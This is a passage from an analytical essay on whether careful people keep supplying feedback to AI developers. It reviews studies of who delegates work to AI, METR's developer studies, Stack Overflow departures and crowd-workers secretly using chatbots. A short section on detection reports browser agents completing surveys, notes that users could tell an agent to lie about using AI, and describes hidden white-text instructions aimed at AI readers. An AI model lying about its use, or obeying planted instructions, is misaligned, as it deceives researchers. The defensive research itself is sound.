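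Such a shift can reduce experts' share of the feedback a company collects, even if each expert delegates less per conversation than a novice does. Imagine a chat service with 100 programmers who each hold ten conversations a week and 400 casual users who each hold five. The programmers account for 1,000 of 3,000 conversations, or 33%. They then move six of their ten weekly tasks into a program that calls the model automatically. They take as much care in their remaining conversations as before, but these now make up only 400 of 2,400, or 17%. If the service asks for a rating in one of every hundred conversations, the programmers' share of the ratings also falls by half.

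Now 200 more casual users join. The programmers' share drops again, to 12%, although no programmer has done anything differently. The company can correct for this second drop more easily than the first, because it can give the programmers' 400 remaining conversations more weight or ask for ratings in more of them. It can't collect feedback through the chat window on the 600 that moved.

Anthropic's figures reflect both kinds of change. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of chats as new sign-ups brought in more casual users, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Experts also write simple prompts when they ask for something like a football score. The fall in schooling therefore describes the prompts and doesn't measure how many experts left.

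A programmer who has moved from chat to Claude Code at a terminal still reads the output and can still send feedback, so the AI developer may gain from coding sessions the feedback it loses from chats. It loses the programmer's judgement only when the work runs with nobody watching. To find out which has happened, an auditor needs feedback counts for each product, broken down by user, which the Index doesn't include.

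### Knowledge of AI

Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions instead of asking how much they thought they knew. In one of their seven studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in the chatbot's text unchanged, which is delegation without any checking). Students who knew less about AI were willing to delegate more. Each additional correct answer went with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student with ten more correct answers would give a rating half a point lower.

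Their explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. A higher opinion of its abilities doesn't explain the result, because people who scored lower on the test rated AI as less capable and feared it more, yet were keener to use it. A study with 1,006 participants tested the explanation by varying the task. People with less knowledge of AI were again more inclined to prefer AI to a human for tasks that seem to call for distinctly human qualities, such as feelings or a sense of humour, but for other tasks, people with more knowledge were more inclined to prefer AI.

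If this reversal carries over to raters' work, raters who know a lot about AI would be the last to hand over judging whether a joke is funny and the first to hand over a calculation. A single figure for the whole pool of raters could then hide two opposite changes.

Most of these studies asked what people would like to do. In the one that asked about past behaviour, 401 online workers reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months, and those with less knowledge of AI reported more use. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed those answers tool by tool and reproduced the overall result, but after adjusting for demographics it found no significant relationship between knowledge of AI and the use of text tools such as ChatGPT. The relationship came from the other tools, such as image generators and sleep monitors, which people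 with less knowledge were more likely to have tried at all. Raters of language models would mostly delegate to text tools, so this study offers little evidence about whether raters who know less about AI would delegate more or less than those who know more.

Knowing about AI is also different from being careful, though a test of AI knowledge may partly measure carefulness. Tully and colleagues included a question that told the undergraduates to tick "married" whatever their marital status. About 42% got it wrong, and whether students got it wrong was weakly correlated with their scores on the AI test (0.13). The main result stayed significant without the students who failed, so inattention doesn't account for it. The researchers did not report whether the inattentive students were keener to delegate, which an auditor would most want to know.

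### Carefulness itself

There is little direct evidence about carefulness. Psychologists have questionnaires for two closely related traits, but neither measures whether someone catches errors. Conscientiousness is how organised, responsible and disciplined people say they are, and need for cognition is how much they say they enjoy effortful thinking.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, searched for studies of how users' personality relates to their use and opinion of language models, and found 12, none about software developers. More conscientious people used AI less in two of the studies and found it more useful in two others. These results may be compatible, since people can find a tool useful and still choose not to use it. Four more studies found no significant association between conscientiousness and the outcomes.

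Wittig and colleagues then surveyed developers themselves, 29 in the first round and 11 a year later. They found associations between AI use and both extraversion and agreeableness, but the association with agreeableness changed direction between rounds. A survey of 29 people has an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation only if the correlation is at least about 0.5, far larger than the links that bigger samples suggest.

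*Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI* (Deng, Liu and Zhai, 2025), one of the two studies that linked conscientiousness to lower use, surveyed 363 students at an American university. After controlling for year of study and native language, it found that students one standard deviation higher in conscientiousness reported using AI about 0.12 standard deviations less.

That would have little effect in the pool of 100 raters. Suppose, generously, that conscientiousness were the same as care and that the heaviest AI users were exactly the people most likely to leave. With the same spread of care and of retention as in that example, a correlation of 0.12 between care and staying would raise average care by 0.6 percentage points. Even this small effect isn't consistent across groups. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* reports no significant link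 between conscientiousness and how often Chinese medical students used AI, though the more conscientious students were more likely to use it to work through clinical cases.

Experiments disagree on whether need for cognition, the enjoyment of thinking, predicts who hands work to AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion (2026)* recorded whether people used AI on the tasks they were given. Enjoyment of thinking did not predict use, but a favourable attitude to AI did. *Designing Against Deskilling (2026)* measured how far people offloaded the answer itself to the assistant. Those who enjoyed thinking more, and those who felt more confident, offloaded less and did better when they later had to work alone. Trust in AI predicted neither offloading nor later performance.

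These results fit together if thoughtful people use AI as often as others but do more of the reasoning themselves. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education (2025)* reviews earlier experiments consistent with this, in which people with a higher need for cognition were less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. If this explanation is right, an auditor could learn almost nothing about who has stopped exercising judgement from a log of who uses AI.

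None of these researchers planted errors in people's work, measured who caught them, and then waited to see who delegated. A manager of a pool of raters can measure catch rates before introducing a new tool, then record when each person first uses it and how much of their work goes through it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between care and delegation, the manager needs about 190 people if care is measured perfectly. With only 20 planted errors per person, and care as varied as in the earlier example, chance makes individual scores less accurate and the number rises to about 270. A manager with 50 raters will detect only a strong relationship.

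Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for the premise is strongest for experts who use coding agents and weakest for naturally careful people. The table shows what each study contributes.

| Study | What it measured about people | What counted as delegation | Who delegated more | Implication for the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Time at Microsoft, job level | Trying autocompletion | Newer and junior developers | Against |
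| Daniotti and colleagues | Years on GitHub | Share of code written by AI | Newcomers | Against |
| Sarkar, as summarised by Schulz | Years of work experience | Accepting an agent's edits | Experienced developers | For, with agents; the reverse with autocompletion |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Expertise at the task, as rated by Claude | Work done per instruction | Experts | For, among people who already use an agent |
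| Anthropic, March 2026 | Time since sign-up | Directive instructions | Newer users | Against, but users who quit are missing; the move of coding to the API could still thin out experts in chat |
| Tully and colleagues | Score on a test about AI | Mostly stated willingness to use AI | People who knew less | Against, but reversed for tasks that seem to need no human qualities |
| Inouzhe Valdes | Score on a test about AI | Reported past use of text tools | No clear difference | Neither |
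| Deng and colleagues | Self-rated conscientiousness | Reported use | Less conscientious students | Weakly against |
| *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* | Self-rated conscientiousness | Reported frequency of use | No clear difference | Neither |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | Enjoyment of thinking | Offloading answers to AI | People who enjoyed thinking less | Against |
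| *The efficiency-gain illusion* | Enjoyment of thinking | Using AI on a task | No clear difference | Neither |

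## Measuring who remains: two cases from programming

The people who delegate first aren't necessarily the ones who stop giving feedback. A programmer may hand most of her coding to an agent and still rate every answer that reaches her. To find out who stops, an auditor needs a cohort, a fixed group of people chosen before a new tool arrives and followed afterward. Researchers have already watched two groups of programmers lose members as AI spread: the paid participants in a productivity study and the users of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

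### How to follow a cohort

The procedure has five steps:

1. List everyone who supplied judgements during a set period, such as the three months before the tool arrives.
2. Record each person's care, using planted errors, along with her subject, job and years of experience. Leave these records alone afterwards.
3. Decide in advance what counts as leaving. Someone who is silent for two weeks may be on holiday, so 90 days without a judgement is a safer rule.
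4. At the end, compare the leavers with the stayers, using the original records.
5. Do the same for a cohort that starts a year earlier, to learn how many people leave in an ordinary year.

Updating the records would bias the comparison. Suppose a platform gives a badge to anyone who completes 500 ratings. By the end of the year, many badge holders will have earned the badge because they stayed long enough. An auditor who counts badges then will conclude that experienced raters are more likely to stay, even if experience had no effect on who stayed.

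The earlier cohort is needed as a baseline because any list of active people shrinks over time, partly since some were unusually active when the list was made. If 60% of careful raters leave in the year after the tool arrives, and 50% of the earlier cohort left in the year before, the tool probably accounts for only about ten percentage points of the loss.

Small pools give only rough estimates. In the earlier example of 50 careful and 50 hurried raters, 40% of the careful raters stayed, compared with 80% of the hurried ones. That 40-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap, such as 55% against 65%, the auditor needs about 370 people in each group. She should also track how much work each person does and how hard it is, or she will miss anyone who stays on the list but withholds the difficult items.

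### The developers missing from METR's study

METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that people and tasks were missing from its measurements of whether AI speeds up programmers. In its first study, from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR started a second study with newer tools in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the second study's results were unreliable.

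The second study covered 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience, ten of whom had taken part in the first study. They worked on their own projects and described each task before starting it. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to the time either group took.

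METR thinks these figures understate the speed-up. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and five hours on each of the other four, or 26% of her time overall. If she leaves those four tasks out of the study, it will underestimate the saving at 10%. Random assignment doesn't correct this error, because it only makes the comparison fair among the tasks she submits.

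Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks in that condition. This undermines the random comparison itself. If developers give up on the longest tasks when they have to work unaided, the unaided tasks they finish will tend to be shorter, and AI will look less useful than it is. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks. METR also had trouble measuring time, since developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

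METR also cut the pay it offered, from $150 an hour in the first study to $50 in the second. It concluded from interviews and surveys that developers stayed away mainly because they expected more from AI, but that the lower rate probably contributed. Because expectations and pay both changed between the studies, the number of refusals can't show how much each mattered. A pay cut may also drive away busy or highly paid programmers, whatever they think of AI.

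METR's two headline results, 19% slower and 18% faster, cover different groups. The first covers everyone in the first study, while the second covers only the ten who returned, so the 37-point difference doesn't show how much the same people changed. To measure that, METR would have to compare the ten's later result with their own earlier one. Any remaining difference would be a composition effect, meaning that it came from who returned.

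The developers missing from the second study were optimistic about AI, but their optimism doesn't show that they were careful. A developer who refuses to work without an agent may have learned to test its output thoroughly, or may have stopped reading it. METR did not measure which was more common. It has published the data from its first study, so researchers could check whether AI had helped the developers who stayed away more than those who came back. Because only ten came back, researchers could detect only a very large difference. Those data would also be little help in judging care, because they record how long developers took and not how many errors they caught. Bugs that other people later found in each developer's work from before August 2025 would be better evidence of how careful that developer was.

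The study is therefore good evidence that withholding happens, but it doesn't show whether withholding makes the remaining pool more or less careful. A company that asks raters to judge code without AI is making much the same request as METR did, and should expect less feedback on the tasks that people most like to delegate. METR is now redesigning the experiment.

### Who stopped asking on Stack Overflow

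On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions without pay. Readers vote posts up or down, the asker can mark one answer as accepted, and users earn reputation points for contributions that others value. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts five days later.

People who answer and vote on the site supply the kind of judgement that AI developers need. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers trained models such as Meta's LLaMA on posts from the site and its sister sites. People who ask questions are looking for judgement rather than giving it. Studies of the site seem to disagree about who left, partly because some count askers and others count answerers.

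In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) studied people who posted questions up to March 2023, using the same months a year earlier as a comparison. They found that the average age of these people's accounts rose after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that newer users were leaving. But the average can also rise because fewer people join, even if no one leaves. Suppose half of a day's 100 questions come from brand-new accounts and half from five-year-old accounts, so the average age is 2.5 years. If new sign-ups then fall by half and existing members post as before, the average rises to 3.3 years.

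del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with sites where ChatGPT was less of a substitute. These were its Russian-language version, a Chinese equivalent and two mathematics sites. Relative to them, posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months. The researchers also sorted posts by how many the author had already written, leaving out the Chinese site, which lacked this information. Averaged over the six months, their estimates imply these falls:

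- 8% in first posts;
- 22% in posts by people with 1 to 10 earlier posts;
- 22% in posts by people with 11 to 100;
- 15% in posts by people with more than 100.

They concluded that ChatGPT had not mainly displaced inexperienced users. But their groups aren't cohorts, because anyone who keeps posting moves up from one group to the next. A person's first post marks their arrival, so the 8% fall reflects fewer people joining in rather than newcomers leaving.

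These definitions may explain part of the conflict with Burtch and colleagues. Someone who opened an account in 2015 and asked her first question in 2023 is an established user by account age but a new one by number of posts. The breakdown by experience also combines questions with answers, and the more experienced users cut their answers more than their questions. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues noticed that the two studies disagreed about new users and left the explanation to later research.

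Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, agree with Burtch and colleagues about questions. They estimate that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions by 14% on average and by 28% by May 2023, with stronger effects among inexperienced users. Fewer people joined, and fewer existing users stayed. The average quality of the remaining questions rose, partly because simple and weaker questions were more likely to disappear, which resembles a composition effect. The questions that people still posted also improved, perhaps because ChatGPT saved them time searching.

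Using votes, a common measure of quality, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found only a slight, short-lived rise in the share of questions with positive scores. But votes come from the readers who remain. If strict voters leave, scores can rise even when the posts are no better.

The shift towards harder questions continued long after those first months. Han and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, posted between November 2020 and November 2025. Basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Neha Sharma that similarly found that many routine questions moved to AI tools, while the more novel problems still needed people.

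Even so, the site probably received fewer advanced questions than before. Han and colleagues estimate that the total number of questions across 30 programming languages ended up about 80% below its earlier trend. If that also holds for Python, the site received 20 Python questions for every 100 that the trend would have produced. About 11 of those 20 were advanced, compared with 15 of the 100.

The rise in difficulty may also be smaller than these shares suggest. Four human graders read 324 questions, and the researchers checked the model's grades only against the 124 on which all four agreed, so the check covered only clear-cut cases. Their other measure, which counts branches and loops in the code people posted, ended up only about 5% above its earlier trend.

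A pool of raters may go through the same change if people send their easy work to AI first. The remaining items would be harder, so raters could catch a smaller share of errors even if they were just as careful as before. Testing them on planted errors of constant difficulty would show whether they had become less careful.

### Who stopped answering

Evidence about answers bears more directly on human feedback. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the cohort method. Among everyone who had posted in the year before ChatGPT's release, the researchers classified those with at least ten posts by what they had done that year. Users counted as consumers if at least 80% of their posts were questions, and as producers if at least 80% were answers. The researchers kept these labels fixed and followed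 the same people for another year. About 95% of users had posted too little to classify.

After the release, consumers asked fewer questions and seemed to answer more, while producers answered less. Kim and colleagues describe the change among consumers as a shift from asking to answering, but by their own counts, the number of consumers who answered fell by more than half, from 7,308 in the first year to 3,413 in the second. Of the first-year group, 2,802 answered again in the second year and 4,506 did not, while another 611 consumers answered for the first time.

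The average number of answers per person still rose, from 2.19 to 2.68. The change splits into three parts:

- The people who continued had already averaged 2.77 answers, against 1.83 for those who stopped. Losing the less active people raised the average by 0.58.
- Those who continued went from 2.77 to 2.75, which lowered it by 0.02.
- The first-time answerers averaged 2.36, which lowered it by another 0.07.

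On average, the people who continued answered about as much as before. The group's total number of answers fell by about 43%. Kim and colleagues also attribute the higher average to people leaving and joining. They give no figures for an earlier cohort, so it isn't clear how many of the 4,506 would have stopped answering anyway.

The weekly averages also leave out anyone who stopped posting. Producers started at about 3.76 answers each per week. If that figure covered all 20,650 producers, they would have written about 4 million answers in a year, but the whole site received only 2.5 million in two years, so the averages must cover only people who posted in a given week. Producers' average fell by about 0.2 answers when ChatGPT came out and kept falling, so those who kept answering were writing fewer answers.

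AI can also change how much a person contributes without making them leave, which is a within-person effect. According to a summary from the Warrington College of Business, Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu found that AI helped people on Stack Overflow answer more, but that relying on it too heavily reduced their participation.

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland studied departures directly in his 2026 working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*, for which he analysed 24,304 contributors over 17 months. Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* reports that less established contributors tended to leave first. Departures of high-reputation users accelerated in a way that those of less established contributors did not, and steadily closed the gap.

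Some of the coverage stresses the second result. The Daily Blog's *AI drives experts from online community* puts it in the headline, although the article reports both, and TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* describes the best contributors as "leaving in droves". But experts can leave at an increasing rate while the group that remains becomes more expert. Suppose a site has 200 high-reputation contributors and 800 others. Each month, 5% of the others leave, while the monthly rate among high-reputation contributors starts at 1% and rises steadily to 4% by the 17th month. About 130 high-reputation contributors and 334 others then remain, so the high-reputation share has risen from 20% to 28%. That share would begin to fall only if high-reputation contributors started leaving at a higher rate than the others.

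The site in this example has still lost 70 experts, and anyone waiting for an expert's answer will notice. Whether the real Stack Overflow became less expert depends on the departure rates of the two groups, which the news reports don't give.

Comparing the periods and groups that the studies cover makes their results easier to reconcile. A change that builds up month by month, like the one Ching describes, would hardly show up in data that end within six months of ChatGPT's release.

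| Study | Period | What it counted | How it grouped people or posts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | To March 2023 | Questions | Age of account | Average account behind a question got older |
| Xue and colleagues | Estimates to May 2023 | Questions | Experience | Fewer but better, with stronger effects among inexperienced users |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | To May 2023 | Questions and answers | Number of earlier posts | Every group posted less; first posts fell least |
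| Kim and colleagues | To November 2023 | Questions and answers, separately | Role before ChatGPT | Producers answered less; many consumers stopped answering |
| Ching | 17 months | Departures | Reputation | Less established users left first; high-reputation departures accelerated |
| Han and colleagues | To November 2025 | Questions | Difficulty | Basic questions nearly disappeared |

Inexperienced people probably took most of their questions elsewhere, while established people gave fewer answers and may later have left in growing numbers. Only the change among established people resembles a loss of careful raters.

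Even there, reputation is an imperfect proxy for care. A user with 10,000 points has written answers that other programmers repeatedly found useful, which is better evidence of her reliability than a job title. But points also accumulate with time and volume, so a user with a thousand adequate answers can outrank one with fifty excellent ones.

When a researcher records reputation can also change the result. Kim and colleagues avoided the measure because the site's public archive gives each user's total only as of the day the archive was created. If a researcher labels users by their totals at the end of the study, those who left in the third month will have had much less time to earn points during the study than those who left in the fifteenth. Low-reputation users would then appear to leave before high-reputation users, even if reputation had no influence on leaving. Ching's results are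 close to this pattern. He can rule out the problem if he used reputation from before ChatGPT's release, but the news reports don't say when he measured it.

### Why experts might leave

Ching calls his explanation signal compression. A programmer who has spent years learning a subject writes visibly better answers than a beginner, and recognition from other users rewards her for the effort. Once AI lets the beginner produce an answer that looks just as good, readers find it harder to tell the two apart. The expert has invested the most, so she loses the most and eventually stops answering.

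In this account, the expert leaves because other people use AI, though she may never have used it herself. Her reason differs from that of the programmer who stops rating because an agent now does her work, but both departures look the same in a list of who stayed. A manager who assumed the expert had become too busy might offer her more money, even though she left because she missed the recognition.

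Data on who left and when can show whether high-reputation users left faster after AI became common, but not why they left. At least two other explanations fit. The first is that experts had less to do because fewer people were asking questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that the shrinking audience made answering less rewarding.

The second is a dispute with the company that runs the site. *Productivity gain, community strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) describes a strike by moderators and vandalism of the site's content amid its AI initiatives. According to the Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, the company had introduced policies on AI-generated content without consulting moderators or contributors. Some moderators and contributors moved to Codidact, a rival site governed by its own community. Those who left were probably among the most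 committed users, so their departure would show up as a loss of experts even if nobody had trouble recognising a good answer.

Kim and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of signal compression, which predicts that producers lose their advantage because askers can no longer recognise expert answers. When ChatGPT came out, the share of producers' answers that askers accepted rose by about 2 percentage points, while the share for consumers fell by 2 points and kept falling. Consumers' answers also became more similar to ChatGPT's, while producers' answers barely changed. Askers seem to have kept recognising expert answers, or to have relied more on names they knew.

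This evidence is inconclusive, partly because a single asker decides which answer to accept, while the recognition Ching has in mind comes from the whole community. The producers' rate may also have risen because the less successful ones stopped answering. And experts may feel that their work no longer stands out even when it still does.

The three explanations predict different patterns of departure, which researchers could check in the site's records. If the dispute was the main cause, departures should cluster after the company's announcements and among moderators. If experts left because they ran out of questions, those in subjects that still drew many questions should have stayed. If signal compression was the main cause, experts should have left soonest in subjects where AI writes convincing answers. But questions fell most in widely used languages such as Python, where AI tends to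 do well, so a fair test would compare experts who lost a similar share of their questions.

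## Detecting raters who pass their work to AI

Stack Overflow's records show when an expert stops answering, but a paid rater who starts copying her verdicts from a chatbot stays on the list of raters and delivers as many ratings as before. Because she counts as retained, the covariance rule shows no effect from her.

Suppose 30 of 100 raters secretly copy the same AI model, so only 70 people are judging. If the developer gives each item to three raters chosen at random and takes the majority verdict, at least two of the three will be copying about 21% of the time, and the model's answer becomes the verdict. Planting errors to test the raters can mislead an auditor. If the model catches 85% of the planted errors, a hurried rater who used to catch 60% will seem to have become more careful after starting to copy it.

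The people behind the accounts may also change, even when the list of accounts stays the same. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on AI-training platforms.

### How common it is

In June 2023, 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, condensed abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words for a dollar each. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) trained a classifier on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries, then applied it to the workers' 46 summaries. It flagged 15 as AI-written at a strict threshold and 21 at a looser one, which gave the much-quoted estimate of 33% to 46%. Keystroke records supported the result, since the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

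The following month, the researchers repeated the task on Prolific, a platform designed for academic research. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of the 168 workers used AI. In a second trial with 720 workers, 27.6% used it when the researchers did nothing to discourage it. The rate was about 16% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use AI and either disabled copying and pasting or showed the abstract as an image.

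Later rates of suspected AI use differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

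A larger study supports the lower figure for Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text that they had apparently not typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. Some may have got it from another person rather than AI. The drop from a third in 2023 may reflect the different tasks rather than a trend. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious for people and easy for AI, while a survey asks for opinions that participants can give quickly.

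Fewer people seem to hand over the whole job to an agent. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study funded by Prolific. The study found probable non-human text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detector had made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detector and that Prolific has a financial stake in the result. The flagged responses may have come from older scripts that fill in forms, since they were of poor quality and chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures.

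In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44% of researchers had seen AI-generated answers. This is a share of researchers, not of answers, so someone who found one such answer among a thousand counts the same as someone who found five hundred. Most of these 44 researchers had expected the problem, but ten took no precautions, and half of those ten didn't know what to do.

### Who does it

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked Prolific participants whether they used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they did. This share is higher than the rates in single surveys partly because it includes people who use AI only occasionally. Fewer than 10% used it very frequently, according to Zulkey's (2024) article for Stanford's business school, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*.

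People who were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using AI. Because the study relied on self-reports, some of these differences may reflect who was more willing to admit it. If the differences are real, demographic checks will miss the loss of some groups' opinions, since a pool may contain the right number of Republicans while AI writes part of their answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that AI's answers were more alike and more positive than people's.

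None of these traits measures care, but the reasons people gave are more informative. Those who never used AI often said that it would make their answers inauthentic or damage the research, while users most often wanted help expressing their thoughts. Many turned to AI when the instructions were unclear. This suggests that scrupulous people are the last to delegate in secret, which is the opposite of the hypothesis that careful people delegate first. But someone can be scrupulous about honesty and still miss errors, and people may give reasons that flatter them.

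In the follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, younger workers were slightly more likely to use AI for the task, and workers who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to do so. Whether a worker uses AI may therefore depend as much on habit as on character.

Suspected AI users did worse on tests than other participants in one study and better in another. Among Xu and Malkin's participants, 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice reading check, compared with 91% of the others. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all the others came from Prolific, so the comparison is mostly between platforms. In the keystroke study, which took place entirely on Prolific, flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest but answered questionnaires less consistently. People who gave the hard questions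 to AI and clicked through the questionnaires themselves would produce this pattern.

If hurried people are the first to delegate in secret, the remaining human judgements are more careful on average. In the earlier pool of 50 careful and 50 hurried raters, suppose 20 hurried raters start copying a model. Average care among the 80 people who still judge rises from 75% to 79%. The developer can't benefit from this without knowing who those 80 are.

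### Signs of AI use

Pasting is the most useful sign of AI use in written answers, but people also paste for innocent reasons. Xu and Malkin found at least one copy or paste in 31% of responses, so they used a narrower rule. They suspected AI use by anyone who copied a passage from the survey and pasted in one from elsewhere, who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or who admitted using AI. They had no independent record of who had used AI, so they couldn't calculate how often this rule was wrong.

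Switching between browser tabs is a much weaker sign. Based on Xu and Malkin's accuracy figures, it would have caught only 24 of the 46 suspected AI users and wrongly flagged 18 of the 153 other participants. An auditor who logs such behaviour should tell raters beforehand and collect as little as possible. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends recording whether someone typed or pasted, without capturing sensitive information.

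Many researchers rely on timing to detect AI use. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 44 respondents who had seen AI use named unusually fast completion as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fast completion is a better sign that someone clicked through without reading, whether or not they used AI.

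Answers from AI also tend to resemble each other. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 participants suspected of using AI chose a scientist, and six of those 16 chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants chose a scientist. Similarity can help an auditor estimate how much of a pool's work comes from AI, but it is poor evidence against one person, since some people would choose Turing without using AI.

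Instructions aimed at AI can stop some agents from completing a survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three browser agents to complete their survey. Gemini's agent refused every time. Claude's completed the basic survey in 17 of 30 attempts and Perplexity's in 21. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Claude's agent completed none of 30 and Perplexity's completed seven. Across all versions of the survey, the agents reported using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. But users could tell an agent to lie, and newer agents may behave differently.

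Some researchers hide instructions in white text on a white background, so that an AI reads them and a person doesn't. Xu and Malkin had heard of successes but did not test the method. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, may also read out the hidden text, so blind raters could be falsely accused of using AI.

Asking people whether they used AI, with no penalty for admitting it, finds some users whom software misses. In the 2023 follow-up, strict signs such as impossibly fast work identified 31 clear users, and 11 of them admitted it. Another 31 people admitted using AI although neither the classifier nor the strict signs had flagged them. Xu and Malkin promised that disclosure would not affect pay, but nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, including the five people there whose pasting looked suspicious. Admissions therefore can't give a reliable rate of AI use.

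A developer can also openly allow raters some help from AI. The guideline for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, mentioned the use of language models and web search. Raters who may use AI to look up facts but must choose between the answers themselves have less reason to hide their AI use, and the developer can record it.

### False accusations

Prolific says that 98.7% of the flags from its check for AI-written answers are correct (the check's precision), and that the check wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine answers. The check combines more than 15 kinds of behaviour. Both figures can be true of the same test only if AI wrote at least about 31% of the answers in it. In a pool where fewer people use AI, a larger share of the flags will be wrong.

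Suppose the check catches 90% of AI users. If 80 of 1,000 raters use AI, it flags 72 of them and about six honest people, so about 7% of the flags are wrong. If only ten use AI, it flags nine of them and still about six honest people, so 40% of the flags are wrong. An honest rater who completes 100 tasks, each checked separately, has a 45% chance of at least one false flag if mistakes are independent. An auditor should therefore look for a pattern of flags before acting.

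Careful raters may also get more false flags than hurried ones. Prolific advises researchers not to use the check when participants have to look things up, because the task then involves switching tabs and pasting. A rater who verifies the dose in a medical answer does the same things. Suppose a developer wrongly dismisses 20% of the careful raters and 4% of the hurried ones in the pool of 100. Average care among the remaining raters falls from 75% to 73.6%.

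Among the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, 17 rejected work, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld pay, often on signs that Velutharambath and colleagues consider unreliable. They recommend instead paying for suspicious answers but setting them aside, then comparing results with and without them. If the results barely change, a developer doesn't need to decide who cheated.

### Why blocking AI can lower quality

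In the 2023 summarising task, AI-written summaries retained 40% of the important keywords from the original abstracts, while human ones retained 31%. Preventing AI use therefore removed some of the better summaries. Asking workers directly not to use AI also lowered keyword retention by about 6% among the summaries the classifier judged human. One possible reason is that these now included summaries by workers who would otherwise have used AI and who wrote less well on their own.

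People can also respond to a block on pasting by putting in less effort. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants answered open questions with words such as "yes" or with unrelated text. Keystroke data was missing from 14% of responses, which suggests that these participants had tampered with the survey's code. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27% still used AI. They advise researchers to allow pasting and log it, because blocking also removes the paste records that would reveal AI use.

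Asking raters not to use AI takes less effort than detecting it. On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from four of 50 participants to none of 50 when the survey included this request, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

The loss of quality matters less when the developer wants representative opinions, because a person's own answer, even if clumsily written, is then more useful than a polished one from a model.

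### From written answers to clicks

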